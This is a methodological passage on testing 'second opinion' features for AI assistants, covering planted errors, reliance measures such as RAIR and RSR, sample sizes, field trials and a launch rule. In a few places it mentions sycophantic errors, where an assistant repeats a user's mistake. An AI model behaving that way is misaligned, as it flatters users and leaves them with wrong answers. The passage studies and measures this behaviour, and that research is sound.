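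Another common method is to write both a right and a wrong answer for every question and choose between them at random for each participant. *The Decision to Verify* used this method so that the wrong answers would not all fall on the harder questions. In a trial of second opinions, however, the second model will nearly always contradict a wrong answer planted on an easy question, because it can easily answer that question correctly. The trial would then make the second opinion look much better than it is on the questions where the first model really fails.

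A safer method is to use the first model's real mistakes and keep the error overlap found in the offline check. Suppose each participant gets 20 questions, 5 of them with wrong first answers. If the second model exposes 40% of the first model's errors, it should contradict 2 of the 5 and repeat the mistake on the other 3. It should also wrongly contradict some of the 15 right answers, at the measured false alarm rate. The wrong answers may fall on harder questions, but the comparison between arms is still fair because every arm gets the same questions.

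The questions must also be ones where advice can make a difference. Tsuchiya and Baba chose tasks that people without AI get right 60% to 70% of the time. Finally, the researchers should correct every planted error before participants leave, especially on questions about health or law.

### Six measures from one table

Suppose participants answer two-option questions, see the assistant's advice and then give a final answer. The participant's first answer, the assistant's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes. The table uses invented counts that match the first section's example of 100 answers.

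| Own answer | First answer | Final answer | First answer only | With second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | 49 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 8 |

Six measures follow from these counts. The last three use the definitions in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

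| Measure | Definition | First answer only | With second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Wrong first answers accepted / all wrong first answers | (2 + 10) / 20 = 60% | (1 + 8) / 20 = 45% |
| Underreliance | Right first answers rejected / all right first answers | (0 + 8) / 80 = 10% | (1 + 11) / 80 = 15% |
| Accuracy | Right final answers / all decisions | 80 / 100 = 80% | 79 / 100 = 79% |
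| Switch fraction | Switches to the first answer / all initial disagreements | (22 + 2) / 40 = 60% | (19 + 1) / 40 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to a right first answer / all cases where only the first answer was right | 22 / 30 = 73% | 19 / 30 = 63% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right own answers kept / all cases where only the participant was right | 8 / 10 = 80% | 9 / 10 = 90% |

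The switch fraction measures influence, not quality, because it counts good and bad switches alike. Researchers also define it in more than one way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes it as the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. By that definition, it would be 24% in one arm and 23% in the other, and the 10-point drop would almost disappear.

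*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAIR and RSR because measuring overreliance doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. In the first-answer arm, participants accepted 12 wrong answers, but they had already given 10 of those themselves. The assistant persuaded them to abandon a right answer only twice. RAIR and RSR exclude every case where the person and the AI initially agree, so they measure only what people do when they disagree with the AI.

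That exclusion makes sense for a single adviser, but it leaves out part of what a second opinion can do. In the table, the second opinion corrected two mistakes that the participant and the assistant had both made, and neither RAIR nor RSR counts those corrections. They also leave out corrections of sycophantic errors, because in those cases the assistant is repeating the user's mistake. A trial of second opinions should therefore publish all eight counts.

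Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR went from 72% to 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlights seem to have helped people accept good advice without making them accept much more bad advice. But final accuracy, which neither ratio measures, was only 54% without highlights and 56% with them, close to what participants had managed alone.

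A combined score can also hide where an improvement comes from. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the explanations did not make people better at spotting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them.

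### Separating too much trust from poor judgement

Another drawback of measuring overreliance is that the score depends on hindsight. Someone who knows nothing about a subject and follows an assistant that is right 95% of the time is acting sensibly, but still counts as overreliant each time the assistant is wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how reliable each piece of it is. Its measure covers cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. Suppose there are 100 such disagreements on two-option questions, and a second model gives one of the two answers each time.

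| The second model sides with | Cases | Assistant right | User right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| The user | 30 | 9 | 21 |

The calculation has four parts:

1. The baseline is the better of two blind rules. Always following the assistant gives 72 right decisions and always following the user gives 28, so the baseline is 72.
2. The benchmark is the best use of the available information. Here that means following whichever side the second model supports, which gives 63 + 21, or 84. A perfect user could therefore gain 12 decisions over the baseline.
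3. Real users follow the assistant in 60 of the 100 cases and make 66 right decisions, which is 18 below the benchmark.
4. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the assistant exactly 60 times would choose 60 of the 70 cases where the second model supports it. That would give 54 right decisions there, 1 in the remaining 10, and 21 where the second model supports the user, or 76 in total.

The loss of 18 has two parts. Users lose 8 decisions (84 − 76) by following the assistant too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They lose another 10 (76 − 66) by following it on the wrong questions, which is discrimination loss. Dividing each loss by the possible gain of 12 makes the figures comparable across studies.

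The two losses need different remedies. Telling users how accurate each source is may correct how often they follow it. To help them choose when to follow it, the designer has to show them what distinguishes a justified objection from a false alarm. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used law school admission test questions. They found, as the original researchers had, that people followed the AI too often, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

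The baseline also shows when an experiment can't succeed. In an earlier study of hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by adding their opinions to the AI's, so no explanation or second display could have made the pair much better than the AI alone.

The benchmark is hard to calculate when every question is different, because a rule fitted to the results can match each one and look perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit from the raw data and a lower limit from groups of similar questions. The method also assumes the user is choosing between two existing answers, so it doesn't suit questions where the user might arrive at a third.

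### When to ask for the user's own answer

Researchers can calculate overreliance, underreliance and accuracy from the assistant's answer, the user's final decision and the correct answer. To calculate the switch fraction, RAIR, RSR and the measure from Guo and colleagues, they also need the answer the user would have given alone. Most researchers get this by asking the user before showing the assistant's advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did so at least once.

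Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may change how they use the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues warn that participants who have worked through a task and committed to an answer may hold on to it, and suspect that this lowered RAIR in their own experiment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers some support. In 206 cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, more confident participants were less likely to adopt the AI's answer. Each additional point on a five-point confidence scale was associated with multiplying the odds of switching by 0.58. If someone at one level had an even chance of switching, someone a point higher would have about a 37% chance. The data came from only 27 people, and the researchers had not planned this analysis.

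Asking people to make their own prediction first may have some benefit. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

Most chatbot users never write down an answer before they ask, so a trial that makes everyone do so will probably underestimate how readily real users accept the AI's first answer. The designer can ask a random half of each arm for an initial answer, calculate RAIR and RSR from that half, and measure overreliance, underreliance and accuracy in the other. Comparing the halves shows how much asking for an initial answer changed behaviour. The no-AI arm can roughly substitute for the missing initial answers, because it shows how often similar people get each question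 right. The sycophancy arms can't be split this way, because the product has to include the user's opinion in the message.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the designer hopes to cut overreliance from 60% to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong-answer decisions in each arm is

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

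Decisions by the same person resemble each other, because some people accept nearly everything and others check nearly everything. If each person makes *m* decisions and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the total number of decisions has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the trial needs 384 × 2.2 / 5, or about 169 people per arm.

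Showing that the design does little harm takes many more. Suppose underreliance is 10% in both arms, and the designer wants to rule out a rise of 3 points or more. The number of right-answer decisions in each arm is

7.84 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 1,570

With 15 right answers per person and the same correlation of 0.3, the factor is 5.2, so the test needs about 544 people per arm. Adding more questions per person would help only a little, because at that correlation the requirement never falls below about 471 people per arm.

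A trial with 169 people per arm could therefore detect the fall in overreliance, but it could rule out only rises in underreliance larger than about 5.4 points. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, a rise of that size would cause almost 5 more wrong decisions in 100, while the fall in overreliance would prevent 1.

Even the 3-point limit is too loose for some products. At 90% accuracy, a 10-point fall in overreliance offsets only a 1.1-point rise in underreliance if the two mistakes are equally harmful. Ruling out a rise that small would take about 11,400 right-answer decisions per arm before the adjustment, or about 3,950 people after it. The 3-point limit is enough if accepting a wrong answer does at least 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The designer has to decide how the two harms compare before choosing the sample size.

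Showing both designs to the same people would require fewer participants, but doubts raised by the second opinions could carry over to the questions without one. In the film-review experiments by Lu and colleagues, frequent disagreement seemed to lower trust in the AI on every review.

Not every arm has to be the full size. The first-answer and second-opinion arms together need about 1,088 people. Paying each of them for half an hour at $20 an hour, the rate Akbulut and colleagues paid, would cost about $11,000. A trial over several days also has to allow for dropouts. Akbulut and colleagues lost almost 10% of people between the first session and the fifth, so a designer who wants 544 people in an arm at the end should start with about 603. The loss should be similar in every arm, as it was in their study. If people who dislike the second opinion leave, the results for the remaining group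 will look better than they should.

### How tests mislead

| Shortcut | How it can mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Half the answers are wrong | Doubt looks more useful than it is | Recalculate for the product's error rate, and run one group at that rate |
| Only two options | Rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one | Include open questions |
| Crowd workers | They may know or care less than real users | Recruit people who use the product |
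| Outdated models | Their mistakes may be easier to notice | Repeat the main arms with current models |
| One session | Reactions change as people get used to the feature | Run the trial for several days |
| No time pressure | People check more than they would in a hurry | Give some participants a deadline |
| Accuracy unreported | Lost right answers stay out of sight | Publish all eight counts |

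Planting errors in half the answers lets researchers observe many decisions about wrong answers with few participants. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was right 86% of the time, but chose examples so that participants saw it right only half the time. The error rate can change a study's conclusion. A design that lowers overreliance by 15 points and raises underreliance by 5 produces 5 more right decisions in 100 when half the answers are wrong, but 3 fewer when 10% are wrong. Researchers can recalculate results for a realistic error rate, but people may also become more trusting when they meet fewer errors, and testing for that requires a group that sees the realistic rate.

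Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis. *AI Knows Best?* compared crowd workers with tutors. When both groups saw only the AI's label, overreliance was 75.5% among crowd workers and 66.0% among tutors. A designer who tests a tool for tutors on crowd workers could therefore overestimate how much room there is to reduce tutors' overreliance.

In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in every group rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful as the days went by, and became more willing to follow its advice. Overreliance on a new assistant may therefore grow after a one-hour trial has ended. A second opinion may not offset that growth, because users may also learn to skip it.

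*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave an AI's estimates an average weight of 0.51, about halfway between ignoring and adopting them. The weight appeared to rise under time pressure.

The failing in the last row of the table may be the most common. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 studies measured overreliance but only 8 measured underreliance, and 6 of the 22 did not use final accuracy.

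### Testing on real users

A design that passes the controlled trial can go to a small, randomly chosen share of the product's users. The company should randomise users, not questions, so that nobody switches versions mid-conversation, and compare everyone in each group, including people who ignored the second opinion or turned it off. Comparing only those who read it would mix the effect of the feature with the habits of careful people. A few weeks are long enough to see whether an early effect fades.

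The company can't plant errors here, because real people will act on the answers. It has to find errors that occur anyway, which may be rare. If 10% of first answers are wrong, reviewers would have to grade about 3,840 conversations per group to find 384 wrong answers. Taking only one conversation from each user avoids the adjustment for repeated decisions.

If the second opinion appears only when the two models disagree, reviewers can concentrate on those conversations. In the example of two models with shared mistakes, the first answer is wrong in half of the disagreements, so about 768 graded conversations per group would contain 384 errors. The company must also run the second model in the background for the comparison group to find the matching disagreements. Reviewers still need to grade a smaller sample of conversations where the models agree, to see how many errors occur when no second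 opinion appears.

**Establishing the truth** takes people and time. The following procedure would work for most factual questions:

1. Remove names and anything that reveals which version the user saw.
2. Have two qualified reviewers answer the user's question from primary sources before they read the assistant's answer.
3. Have them grade the first answer and the user's decision separately, as right, wrong, incomplete or impossible to determine.
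4. Send disagreements to a third reviewer.
5. Record the sources and the date to which the verdict applies.

Neither model in the test should act as a reviewer, because models tend to favour answers that contain mistakes like their own. Reviewers should also check answers against the facts as they stood on the date of the test, because facts change. One question in *The Decision to Verify* asked which country has the most forest per person. The right answer was Suriname when the experiment took place, but a later ranking put Guyana first, so a reviewer who used that ranking would have marked right answers wrong.

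The company can check some answers against what happened later, such as whether code passed its tests or an airline let a passenger board. It can ask people about these outcomes in follow-up messages, but those whose plans went badly may be more likely to reply, so it should compare response rates between the groups.

**Finding out what users decided** is often harder than finding out whether the answer was right, because the conversation may end before they act. The company can ask a random sample of users what they did and supplement their answers with logs of behaviour. Liu and colleagues used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of three seconds or more while people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. They scored overreliance by how much planted misinformation ended up in the finished work, then looked for patterns of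 behaviour that went with high or low scores.

| Lower overreliance | Higher overreliance |
|---|---|
| Read the task carefully before starting | Skipped this reading |
| Moved to specific places and edited what they had pasted | Jumped between prominent parts of the page |
| Worked more independently after checking the reply | Kept returning to the model's reply |
| Copied selectively | Copied and pasted whole sections often |
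| | Hesitated, then accepted the misinformation |

These traces are useful as warnings, but they don't prove that anyone accepted an error, since copying a whole answer is sensible when the answer is right. Liu and colleagues told participants to use GPT-4, so the patterns may differ with newer assistants and with people who choose whether to use one. A designer can use the controlled trial to check whether the traces predict who accepts a seeded error. This check should use participants whose data wasn't used to find the patterns. Traces that do predict this can help monitor the product between rounds of grading. Users should know about the logging and be able to refuse it.

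### A rule for launching, changing or withdrawing

The company should write its rule before it sees the results. The quantity to judge is the net benefit per 100 answers:

net benefit = (1 − *a*)·*k*·*Do* − *a*·*Du*

As before, *a* is the assistant's accuracy, and *k* is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. *Do* is the fall in overreliance and *Du* is the rise in underreliance, both in percentage points. The company also sets the minimum benefit that would justify the feature's cost and the time it takes to read. On open questions, a user who rejects a wrong answer may only end up with another wrong one, so the company should count right and wrong final decisions directly instead of using the formula.

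| Field result (95% confidence interval) | Decision |
|---|---|
| Entirely above the minimum, including in the final weeks | Launch |
| Includes the minimum, or above it only for some kinds of question | Change the design or limit where it appears, then test again |
| Entirely below the minimum, or a second version has also failed | Withdraw |

Suppose the field test uses an assistant that is right 90% of the time and finds that overreliance fell by 8 points and underreliance rose by 2. On everyday questions, where *k* is 1, the net benefit per 100 answers is 0.8 − 1.8, a loss of 1. On questions about medicines or entry rules, where *k* might be 5, it is 4 − 1.8, a gain of 2.2. If the interval around that gain lies above the minimum, the company should launch the feature for those questions and leave it off for the rest.

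After the launch, the company should keep a small random group of users without the feature and repeat the offline check whenever either model changes. With these effects and *k* at 5, the design breaks even when 4.8% of first answers are wrong. If a new model raised the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 96% and users behaved as before, a feature that had helped overall would start to do more harm than good.
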